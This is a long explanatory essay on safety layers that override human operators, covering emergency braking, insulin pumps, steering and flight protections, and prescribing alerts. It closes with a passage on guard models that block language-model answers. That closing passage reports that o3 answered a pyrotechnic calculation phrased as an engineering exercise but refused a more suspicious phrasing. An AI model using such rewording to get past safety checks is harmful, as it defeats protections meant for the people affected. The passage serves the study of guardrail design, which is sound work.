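The example car has a mixed case. If the patch is a real obstacle 25 m away, braking at b m/s² leaves an impact speed whose square is 400 − 50b. The energy of the crash therefore falls in a straight line as braking increases. The cost of unneeded braking probably bends upward, because a light touch of the brakes bothers nobody while a hard stop may cause a rear-end collision. If an unbraked crash costs 100, a full unneeded stop costs 1, and the cost of unneeded braking grows with its square, the expected loss is

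100p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ².

The minimum is at λ = 50p/(1 − p), or at λ = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The car should brake at 2 m/s² when p = 0.5%, at 4 m/s² when p = 1%, and fully when p is about 2% or higher. With losses this unequal, partial braking is best only when the monitor is almost sure that nothing is there.

### One right flag in a hundred

A probability of 1% sounds too low to bother with, but it is what a good monitor delivers when harm is rare. Take a layer that checks a million outputs, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

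- harmful outputs: 100, of which the monitor flags 99;
- harmless outputs: 999,900, of which the monitor flags 9,999.

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, or about one in a hundred. The monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones, but nearly all its flags are wrong because harmless outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose that a missed harm does 100 units of damage and an unneeded override does 1. If p is the probability that a flagged output is harmful, overriding it does less expected damage than letting it through when 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means p above 1/101, or about 0.99%. For this monitor, p is 0.98%, so overriding every flagged output does very slightly worse than having no layer.

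Now give the layer a cheaper response, a warning that costs 0.05 each time and prevents half the harm.

| Response to a flag | Cost of the responses | Cost of remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Override | 9,999 | 100 | 10,099 |
| Warning | 505 | 5,050 | 5,555 |

The warning nearly halves the total even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100. It would still be worth giving if it prevented only about 5% of the flagged harm. This margin matters because people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false.

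The result depends as much on the error rates as on the harm each kind of error does. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, would raise about six false alarms a minute. No driver would tolerate that many, even if they were only warnings, so a car's monitor needs a far lower false alarm rate than the one in this example.

### Warning first and overriding later

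With these costs, the layer should do nothing when p is below 0.1%, because a warning would cost more than it saves. It should warn when p is between 0.1% and 1.9%, and override when p is above 1.9%. The threshold for overriding has risen from 1% to 1.9% because the override is now compared with a warning rather than with doing nothing.

Staged intervention is useful because the evidence improves as a car approaches a real obstacle. As p rises through the bands, the driver gets a warning first and braking afterwards. If the patch is a shadow, p falls again and the driver has only heard a beep.

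The layer can gain a lot by only warning at the first flag and overriding if a second check agrees. If the two checks make independent errors, 98 of the 99 harmful outputs get a second flag, but only 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones do. About half of the overrides are then right, and the total cost falls from 5,555 to about 750. In practice, the errors are seldom independent. A shadow that causes an error in one camera image will probably cause the same error in the next, which is one reason to use a different sensor for the second check.

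Light braking as a middle stage gives the layer nearly twice as long to find out what the patch is. A car 45 m from the obstacle that holds 20 m/s reaches the last point where it can brake in time after one second. If it brakes at 3 m/s² instead, that point comes after 1.9 seconds, when the car is 13 m from the obstacle and has slowed to 14 m/s. If the intervention turns out to be unneeded, the driver has been slowed only mildly.

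### What stages cost when time is short

Every stage before the override delays it. Suppose a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 30 m ahead. If the layer brakes at once, the example car stops with 5 m to spare. If the layer first warns for 0.8 seconds and the driver does not respond, the example car covers 16 m before it starts to brake and hits the stationary car at 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

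A layer should therefore skip stages it has no time for. Regulators learned this with heavy vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defined the warning phase as the one directly before emergency braking. A revision of the United Nations rule for heavy vehicles introduced much stronger braking for stationary objects even when the driver has had no alert, according to IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022). Rear-end crashes involving such vehicles had killed over 1,000 people in six European countries between 2016 and 2018. In more than half of the collisions, the heavy vehicle hit something that was stationary or had just stopped.

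### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the staged safety layer that most people are likely to encounter. A camera or radar monitors the road, and the car warns the driver of an imminent collision, then brakes by itself if the driver does not do enough. Such systems typically start braking one to two seconds before the calculated crash, which is 20 to 40 m away at 20 m/s (Seiniger, *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, 2021). On 2 December 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said that 20 carmakers had met the last target of a voluntary pledge, so nearly all new light vehicles sold in the US now have AEB (CollisionWeek, *Automakers Complete Automatic Braking Pledge as NHTSA Proposes Delaying Federal Mandate*, 2026).

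UN Regulation 152 covers cars and light vans. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) includes its full text and would apply it in Australia from November 2027. The US equivalent is the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| Requirement for a car ahead | UN Regulation 152 | US Standard 127 |
|---|---|---|
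| Warning | At least 0.8 s before braking, or at the start of braking if time is too short | Before braking, with no fixed lead |
| Braking | A demand of at least 5 m/s² | Enough to avoid contact in the tests |
| Working speeds | At least 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 145 km/h |
| No contact with a stationary car | Up to 42 km/h, or 40 km/h fully loaded | Up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |

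The UN rule requires the 0.8-second warning only at speeds where braking alone can no longer prevent the collision. At lower speeds, the car may stop itself without this lead time. Australia has proposed simplifying this requirement, according to papers from a June 2026 working group listed on GlobalAutoRegs. For pedestrians and cyclists, who can enter the road with little notice, the UN rule requires only that the warning come no later than the braking.

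The braking is also partly graded. Under the UN rule, the system may brake harder than 5 m/s² for a very short time during the warning, to get the driver's attention. Later it may ease or stop the braking if the risk falls. The US rule also allows a small amount of unneeded braking. In one of its tests, a car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which is harmless but can look like an obstacle to radar. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. This fits a loss from unneeded braking that is small when the braking is light and grows quickly as it gets harder.

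The US standard raises the problem of acting on uncertain evidence. If the brakes deliver 8 m/s², a car travelling at v m/s must start braking at least v/16 seconds before it would otherwise crash. That is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h, so at the higher speed the monitor has to predict the crash twice as far ahead. A car that must avoid all contact at high speed therefore has to brake on weaker evidence.

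Carmakers are suing to block the US rule requiring automatic emergency braking. Their trade association says it would make cars drive unpredictably and frustrate drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. On 24 November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) says the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on the dangers of unexpected braking, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

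### How many crashes AEB prevents, and how often it brakes for nothing

The largest body of US evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the government pool data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It compared each group's front-to-rear crashes with its crashes of a type that AEB should not affect, to allow for differences in how much people drive.

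| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| With moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| With fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The reduction in all front-to-rear crashes rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models. It was much smaller for collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cars that could also brake for pedestrians had 8.5% fewer such injury crashes than cars that could not (interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

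Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so these figures measure the combined effect of warning and braking. The lane-keeping results do separate warning from intervention. Cars that only warned drivers drifting out of their lane had 2% fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road, which was not statistically significant. Cars that also steered had 5.3% fewer, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries, and both reductions were significant. The confidence intervals for warning and steering overlap, so the comparison is suggestive at best. PARTS also had no record of whether drivers had left these systems on. Still, a designer should not assume, as in the worked example, that a warning prevents half the harm without measuring it.

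Evidence on unneeded braking is much thinner. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports 18 complaints and says the investigation is still active. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a curve set off braking. The German Federal Ministry of Transport's *Emergency braking systems* describes road tests in which false warnings and false braking occurred on motorways only in a few cases at construction sites.

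These reports do not conflict, because a fault can be too rare to appear in a road test and still produce complaints from a large fleet. But nobody can calculate a rate of unneeded braking from 18 complaints without knowing the distance driven and the number of drivers who never complained, so there is no figure to compare with the 49% to judge whether the thresholds are set correctly.

### Suspending or reducing insulin

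Insulin pumps have both binary and graded safety layers, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. A person with type 1 diabetes wears a pump that delivers insulin all day at a set background rate, and a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause unconsciousness. The safety layer's fallback is to stop delivering insulin. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so the layer has to act before glucose gets too low, based on a prediction that may be wrong.

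A binary layer suspends insulin delivery when it predicts low glucose. One commercial pump stops if glucose is below 70 mg/dL or if it predicts a reading below 80 within half an hour, and restarts once glucose begins to rise.

Hughes, Patek and colleagues (2010) published a graded alternative in *Hypoglycemia Prevention via Pump Attenuation and Red-Yellow-Green "Traffic" Lights* and tested it on simulated patients. Their pump divides the background rate by a factor that grows with the risk of a low:

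delivered rate = background rate / (1 + kR).

The constant k sets how strongly the pump reacts for a given patient. The risk R is zero at or above about 112.5 mg/dL. Below that, with G for glucose in mg/dL,

R = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

With k = 1, chosen here for illustration, the pump delivers these shares of the background rate:

| Glucose | Risk R | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
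| 112.5 mg/dL | 0 | 100% |
| 90 mg/dL | 1.7 | 37% |
| 70 mg/dL | 7.8 | 11% |
| 54 mg/dL | 18.5 | 5% |

This is a weighted mix of the background rate and zero, with λ = kR/(1 + kR). The weight never reaches 1, so the proof for weighted mixing does not apply. Grading still suits the problem, because a small cut in insulin for half an hour does little harm if the prediction was wrong, while a long suspension can leave glucose too high.

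*A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) measured how predictive insulin suspension affected both low and high glucose. For 42 nights, 45 people aged 15 to 45 slept with a system that randomly switched suspension on or off each night. Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or lower on 21% of nights with suspension on and 33% with it off, but morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 27% of nights with it on and 21% with it off.

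A later design had no such visible drawback. In the PROLOG trial, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) had 103 people aged 6 to 72 use a pump for three weeks with predictive suspension and three weeks without, in random order. Participants spent 2.6% of the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL with suspension and 3.2% without, and their average glucose was the same.

Brown, Beck and colleagues (2020) directly compared suspending insulin with continuously adjusting it in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 109 people who had used a continuously adjusting pump for six months either to keep it (54 people) or to switch to predictive suspension (55 people). Over the next 13 weeks, the continuous group's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 67.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the suspension group. After adjusting for participants' earlier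 results, the difference was 5.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 8.3.

The continuous pump's better result doesn't isolate the effect of graded override, because the pump could also add insulin. It raised the background rate when it predicted high glucose and gave extra correction doses, which a pump that can only suspend insulin cannot do. The benefit was in high glucose, which the extra insulin would lower. Time above 180 mg/dL was 6.0 points lower with the continuous pump, which accounts for the whole difference, while time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups. Testing whether gradual reduction prevents lows better than suspension does would require a pump that can reduce insulin by degrees but never add any.

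## Whether the operator may overrule the safety layer

A safety layer that acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes be wrong, and the operator may be the only one able to notice. An operator who insists can overrule soft protection but not hard protection.

Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* (roughly, "Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), gives a case for letting the operator overrule the safety layer. A petrol tanker brakes so suddenly that the driver behind cannot stop in time, and the driver swerves right without checking the next lane, where another car is approaching. Under hard protection, the steering wheel locks or turns without effect, and the car continues towards the tanker. The startled driver turns the wheel harder and runs out of time. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes harder to turn, but the driver can still leave the lane if they would rather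 risk hitting the other car than hit the tanker. The example car is in the same position 20 m from the obstacle, where only swerving can still prevent the crash.

Letting the operator overrule the layer can also cause a crash. If there is no emergency ahead and the driver is changing lanes because they have not seen the other car, they can still push through the heavy steering, and will hit the car that the layer had correctly detected.

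Inagaki chooses between hard and soft protection based on the type of error. In a slip, people do something other than what they meant to do, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake in a car park. If the layer can detect from the surroundings that nobody would want full acceleration there, hard protection does not go against the driver's wishes, because the driver wanted to stop. In a mistake, people do what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong. A lane change in front of a faster car might be a mistake, or the driver may have seen the car and judged it far enough away, or may be avoiding something worse. No sensor can reliably distinguish these cases, so Inagaki prefers soft protection here and accepts that some real mistakes will end in accidents.

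It also matters who the operator is. The aviation researcher Charles Billings held that the user almost always knows more about the situation than the machine. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, replies that this may be true of an airline pilot who trains throughout a career, but most drivers get no further training once they have a licence. A driver who is alert in the morning may also be drowsy at night.

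### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. In its usual modern wording it runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
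| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A collision warning is near level 4 because it leaves the decision with the driver. An approval prompt for an AI agent is level 5. Hard protection starts at level 7, where the layer acts without asking and the person learns of it afterwards.

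Soft protection does not fit anywhere on the scale. The safety layer acts without permission, as at level 7, but the person can overpower the action while it is happening. The scale ranks systems mainly by what happens before the computer acts and by what the computer reports, so it has no level for a driver and a safety layer applying opposing forces to the steering wheel.

Inagaki and two colleagues later proposed a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving the operator time to veto it. The announcement is meant to prevent an automation surprise, in which the operator can't work out what the machine is doing or why.

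### The argument for acting without permission

Many engineers and regulators start from the principle that the human must have final authority. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) use elementary probability to argue that a machine should sometimes take control anyway.

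They separate two situations. In one, the driver fails to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply. In the other, the driver starts to do something dangerous, such as moving into an occupied lane. Either way, the layer has to judge both the traffic and the driver, and it can misjudge each of them. For a dangerous lane change, if the two judgements fail independently,

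P(collision avoided) = P(layer detects the lane change) × P(layer detects the danger) × P(driver gives way).

With hard protection, the last factor is 1 because the driver has no choice. With soft protection or a warning, it is usually lower. Suppose the layer detects 95% of lane changes and 95% of dangers, and wrongly judges 5% of safe lane changes to be dangerous. Suppose 60% of drivers give way to a warning and 70% to a stiff steering wheel.

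| Response | Dangerous lane changes that end safely | Safe lane changes that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 54% | 5% |
| Soft protection | 63% | 5% |
| Hard protection | 90% | 5% |

Hard protection prevents at least as many collisions as the alternatives, whatever values the formula uses. Similarly, automatic braking prevents more collisions than a warning, because drivers may ignore the warning or respond too late.

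The last column complicates the argument. All three responses are wrong equally often, but a wrong warning only annoys the driver, a wrongly stiffened wheel takes some effort to turn, and wrongly applied hard protection stops a manoeuvre the driver was right to make. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this and doubt that engineers can easily reduce the 5%. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits both cautious and confident drivers. The layer could wait for better evidence, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Waiting is less of a problem for automatic action, which is another point in its favour.

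They prove that hard protection prevents the most accidents when the driver is wrong. Whether it is best overall depends on how often the driver is right and how valuable the blocked manoeuvre was. They suggest combining the two kinds of authority, so that the machine can take control without asking and the driver can take it back.

### When the right to insist is worth having

A small extension of their model shows what soft protection has to achieve. Let p be the probability that the layer is right to intervene, C the cost of a collision, and K the cost of blocking a manoeuvre that the driver was right to make. A share a of drivers push through the resistance when they are wrong, and a share b when they are right. The expected losses are

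hard protection: (1 − p)K

soft protection: p·a·C + (1 − p)(1 − b)K.

Hard protection has the lower loss when

p/(1 − p) > (b/a) × (K/C).

Say 30% of drivers push through when they are wrong (a) and 90% when they are right (b), so b/a = 3. If a blocked lane change is a hundredth as bad as a collision, hard protection is better whenever p, the probability that the driver is wrong, is above about 3%. If blocking the manoeuvre causes an equally bad crash, as with the tanker, hard protection is better only when p is above 75%.

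The ratio b/a measures whether the driver's insistence carries any information. If drivers push through equally often whether they are right or wrong, a equals b, and soft protection amounts to choosing at random between hard protection and no protection. On average, that can't beat the better of the two. So soft protection is worth having only if drivers with a good reason push through more often than drivers without one, and a design that makes pushing through a reflex removes that difference.

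### Experiments with unsafe lane changes

Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, tested the three responses in a driving simulator. When a driver began to move towards a car in the blind spot, the layer either sounded a warning, made the steering wheel heavier, or cancelled the steering so that the car stayed in its lane. Cancelling prevented more collisions than the heavier wheel, which prevented about as many as the warning. These results fit the probability model if drivers give way to a heavier wheel about as readily as to a warning. Drivers found cancelling as acceptable as the other two responses.

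That comparison tested the layer on the hazard it was designed for. Husam Muslim and Makoto Itoh went on to study what happens when drivers meet hazards it can't handle. The fullest account is in Muslim's doctoral thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020). Forty-eight people drove at 80 km/h and had to overtake slower cars. Half had soft protection, which raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 to as much as 9.6 newton-metres and sounded an alert. The other half had hard protection, which disconnected the steering wheel and held the car in its lane. One tone announced the takeover, a second signalled that the danger had passed, and a third marked the return of control three seconds later.

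Each driver met four dangerous situations. In two of them, a car sat in the blind spot, where the layer could detect it. In another, a car came up from behind at 100 km/h. The layer could not detect this car, and nobody had told the drivers about that limit. In the last, the layer stopped the driver from hitting a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the car ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone would almost certainly fail, so the driver had to steer. Each figure in the table is the number of collisions in 48 events.

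| Situation | Type of collision | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the layer's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Within the layer's limits | With the car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Beyond the layer's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Beyond the layer's limits | With the car ahead | 9 | 20 |

Hard protection worked as designed, but when the hazard was beyond its limits, drivers who had it hit the car ahead more than twice as often as drivers with soft protection, a statistically significant difference. They also braked later. Alzamili suggests that a steering wheel with no connection to the car's direction may have distracted them.

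Across all events, drivers had 39 collisions with soft protection and 43 with hard. The totals are close only because the researchers made half of the situations exceed the layer's limits. Based on the counts in the table, hard protection would result in fewer collisions overall if less than a third of dangerous situations were beyond its limits, and more if the share were higher. The counts are too small to fix that threshold precisely, but they show why designers need to know what share of dangerous situations a layer can handle before they make it impossible to overrule. In an earlier experiment, *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions* (Muslim and Itoh, 2016) similarly found more collisions when drivers had to avoid a sudden change in traffic while the layer was intervening.

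### Mixing the two, and training the driver

For a second experiment, the researchers extended the layer's coverage to fast cars coming from behind and added an adaptive version that chose the kind of protection based on what the driver could see. If the driver could see part of the other car through the window or in a mirror, the layer stiffened the wheel by an amount that depended on that car's position. If the other car was hidden in the blind spot, the layer cancelled the driver's steering. The reasoning resembles the inequality above, since a driver who can't see the hazard knows little about it compared with the layer.

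Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* reports results for 40 drivers in four groups of ten. Each driver faced four hazards.

| Protection | Collisions in 40 events |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Soft | 10 |
| Adaptive | 5 |
| Hard | 0 |

No collisions occurred under hard protection, but every hazard in this experiment was within its limits, so the weakness found in the first experiment could not appear. Drivers trusted the adaptive version more, and Muslim and Itoh regard it as a balance between safety and trust. However, drivers using the adaptive version had five collisions that hard protection might have prevented.

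In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2021) then trained drivers instead of changing the layer. They had 42 people drive once a week for four weeks. In the first week, the drivers had no help and crashed in 77 of 168 dangerous overtakings. In the second week, with the adaptive layer and a two-page description of it, they crashed in 26. Crashes fell to 8 in the third week, after half an hour with an illustrated manual, and to zero in the last week, after half an hour of practical training.

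Nine of the 26 crashes in the second week happened in the blind-spot scenario, where the layer had cancelled the driver's steering. The layer controlled only direction, and the driver still controlled speed. A safety layer can therefore fully override one control and still depend on the driver's cooperation through another. Even in the last week, drivers had 21 near-crashes, 18 of them in this scenario.

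The study had no group that practised for a month without training, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of meeting the same four hazards every week. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge this. Few car owners would take a course like this, and real hazards don't repeat every week.

### Which interventions drivers accept

Drivers switch off systems they dislike, so acceptance affects safety as well as comfort. Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in earlier simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but not a layer that blocked their lane changes, even though that layer never made an error. They conjecture that people accept a machine doing what they failed to do but resent it stopping them from doing what they want.

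This seems to conflict with Itoh and Inagaki's finding that hard protection was as acceptable as the alternatives. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) offers a possible explanation. It found that drivers accepted an unrequested intervention as long as it could not surprise them. Drivers may tolerate a wheel that has stopped working if they understand why it has stopped.

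Other results fit this explanation. In Alzamili's first experiment, drivers preferred hard protection when the hazard was within the layer's limits and soft protection when it was not. In *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024) studied a simulated automated car that cancelled the driver's steering while it braked in an emergency. Four of eight respondents were at least slightly satisfied when another car was alongside, but seven of ten were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied when the next lane was empty. In the second case they had a way out and could see no reason for the refusal. The groups were very small, so the proportions mean little, but a designer could easily act on the pattern by showing the driver what the layer has detected.

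Regulators have also worried about the opposite reaction, that drivers will trust the layer too much. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, describes how Japan at first limited emergency braking to reducing the damage from a crash, for fear that drivers would stop watching the road if it prevented crashes altogether. He doubts that this would happen with a system that acts only in emergencies. Drivers seldom see it work, and if it fails they have no time to step in, so relying on it means risking their lives for a few seconds of free time. The argument is plausible for a driver who thinks it through, but it is not evidence about how drivers behave over years of use.

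### Airbus and Boeing

The two largest makers of airliners differ on whether the pilot may overrule the safety layer. Both use fly-by-wire controls on their newer aircraft, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands before the rudder, elevators and ailerons move. The computers also help keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely.

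The flight computers on an Airbus such as the A320 normally enforce hard limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, they will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 g or let the wings stall. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, so if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep going by pushing harder.

Supporters of soft limits point out that regulators require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times its maximum expected load. An aircraft with a 2.5 g limit should therefore survive up to 3.75 g, perhaps with damage. A pilot about to hit a mountain might accept that damage to avoid it, but a hard limit would prevent the manoeuvre. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The captain recovered with a pull of about 5 g that damaged the aircraft,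 and everyone on board survived. But bank protection might well have stopped the roll, so the example also supports hard limits.

The advantage of hard limits is speed. A pilot who hears a terrain warning in an Airbus can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest climb the wings can sustain. With soft limits, the pilot has to find that limit by feel while frightened, and may pull too little or too much.

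Comparing the two makers' accident records can't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Fatal accidents are rare, and those in which a protection limit determined the outcome are rarer still. The fleets also differ in age, routes, airlines and training. Accident records omit flights in which a protection prevented a stall or a pilot safely pushed past a soft limit. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are not evidence against soft limits, because they began with faulty automatic commands, not with a pilot overpowering a correct protection.

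Hard protection is also not always active on an Airbus. In 2009, ice caused Air France Flight 447 to lose its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Without reliable data, the computers turned off the stall protection. A pilot then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The crash was not a failure of hard limits, since they were not active, but it should still count in evaluating them because pilots who normally fly with hard limits get little practice without them. A fair test would put the same pilots through the same emergencies in a simulator and change only the protection, as the lane-change experiments did for drivers.

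### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians of dangerous drug combinations, but they dismiss most of the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, which suggests that clinicians who overrule a warning often have good reason, though far from always.

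Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-absolute block in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia to either the block or usual practice. They counted a success if, in the ten minutes after an alert, the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered it.

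Clinicians took the action the alert was designed to prompt in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) with the block and in 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early, after about six months, because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others.

By a rough calculation, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 successes at the control group's rate instead of 111, so the block prevented about 85 orders of the combination. It also delayed four treatments, which is one known delay for about every 21 prevented orders. If a delay does as much harm as a serious bleed, the block is worthwhile only if more than one in 21 of the prevented orders would have led to a bleed. We can't tell whether that many would have, because the trial measured prescribing and not bleeding, and there may have been delays that nobody found.

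The same team also tested a softer alert. In a trial with 1,963 clinicians, they compared a standard warning about combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers with a custom one that clinicians had to answer before continuing. The custom alert did no better, with clinicians responding as intended 25% of the time, against 28% with the standard warning. Adding some resistance changed little by itself, as with the stiff steering wheel and the warning sound.

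*Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) found that blocking alerts often improved care, but some of the studies it reviewed also reported delays and clinicians working around the blocked step. A workaround can be worse than an official override because the software may be unable to monitor the decision at all.

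### Designing the right to overrule

A safety layer can also let the operator overrule it only with a second person's agreement. For example, a hospital can require a pharmacist to approve a blocked order before it goes through, which brings in someone who did not make the original error. This works only if the second person can answer in time, so it suits a prescription that can wait ten minutes, but not an urgent dose or an emergency swerve. When there is no time to ask anyone, the designer has to decide in advance who is more likely to be right. The adaptive steering layer, for instance, let drivers overrule it only when they could see the hazard.

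The action that overrules the safety layer should be easy for an operator who has a reason to use it and unlikely for one who doesn't. Pushing harder on the steering wheel is a poor choice because a startled driver does it anyway. Using the accelerator to cancel automatic braking is worse, because a driver who hits it instead of the brake also cancels the protection against that mistake. A separate button would avoid this problem, but a driver may not find it in the second or two available. Alternatively, the layer could ignore the accelerator when it detects a likely pedal error, as in Inagaki's car park example, and otherwise let the accelerator cancel the braking.

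An operator's override should normally last for one manoeuvre or one order. The soft steering layer in Alzamili's experiments switched off as soon as the driver pushed through it, which respects the driver's decision but leaves no help if that decision is wrong. A layer could instead stop responding to the hazard the driver has accepted but still respond to a new one. Hard protection also needs a time limit. In the motorbike scenario, the layer kept hold of the steering after a second hazard had made steering necessary, so a release rule needs to check more than the original danger.

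Each record of an intervention should include what the safety layer detected, what it did, whether the operator overruled it, and what happened next. With enough of these records, a designer can choose between hard and soft protection by estimating how often operators overrule the layer when they are right and how often they do so when they are wrong.

Soft protection produces better records than hard protection. If a driver overrules the layer and no harm results, an engineer can check whether the layer was wrong, whereas if hard protection blocks the manoeuvre, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. This is a reason to make a new layer soft where its errors are still unknown, and to harden it only in situations where the records show that people who overruled it were nearly always wrong.

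## Overriding the text and actions of language models

The rules for cars and aircraft work on numbers. The layer measures a distance, and braking at 6 m/s² is halfway between braking at 4 and braking at 8. A language model produces text, which has no obvious distance or average. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character and may kill the patient, while rewording all of the advice may change nothing that matters. No text is halfway between a recipe for a poison and a refusal to give one. Deleting half of the recipe might help, but the remaining half may be all the reader needed.

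The safe set is also hard to define. For a car, harm means a collision, and physics determines which states lead to one. The harm from an answer usually happens later and elsewhere, and depends on who reads it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. Two prompts asked for the same calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, so a layer that looks only at the request can block an answer under one wording and allow it under another.

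Chat is easier than driving in one respect, because designers can always fall back on a refusal. A refusal is like a stopped car, since in most conversations nothing gets worse while the user goes without an answer. The simplest safety layers use this fallback.

### Blocking the answer

Most chatbot guardrails are binary overrides. A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text, checks the request, the answer or both. If it flags either one, the user gets a refusal.

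The guard can check the answer once it is complete, but chatbots normally display text while the model is still writing, so the user may read unsafe text before the guard can block it. The guard can instead check after every token (a word or part of a word). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one guard for finished text and another that checks each token. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-by-token checks produce unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, because a fragment of a sentence carries too little meaning. Its own guard checks each whole sentence before releasing it.

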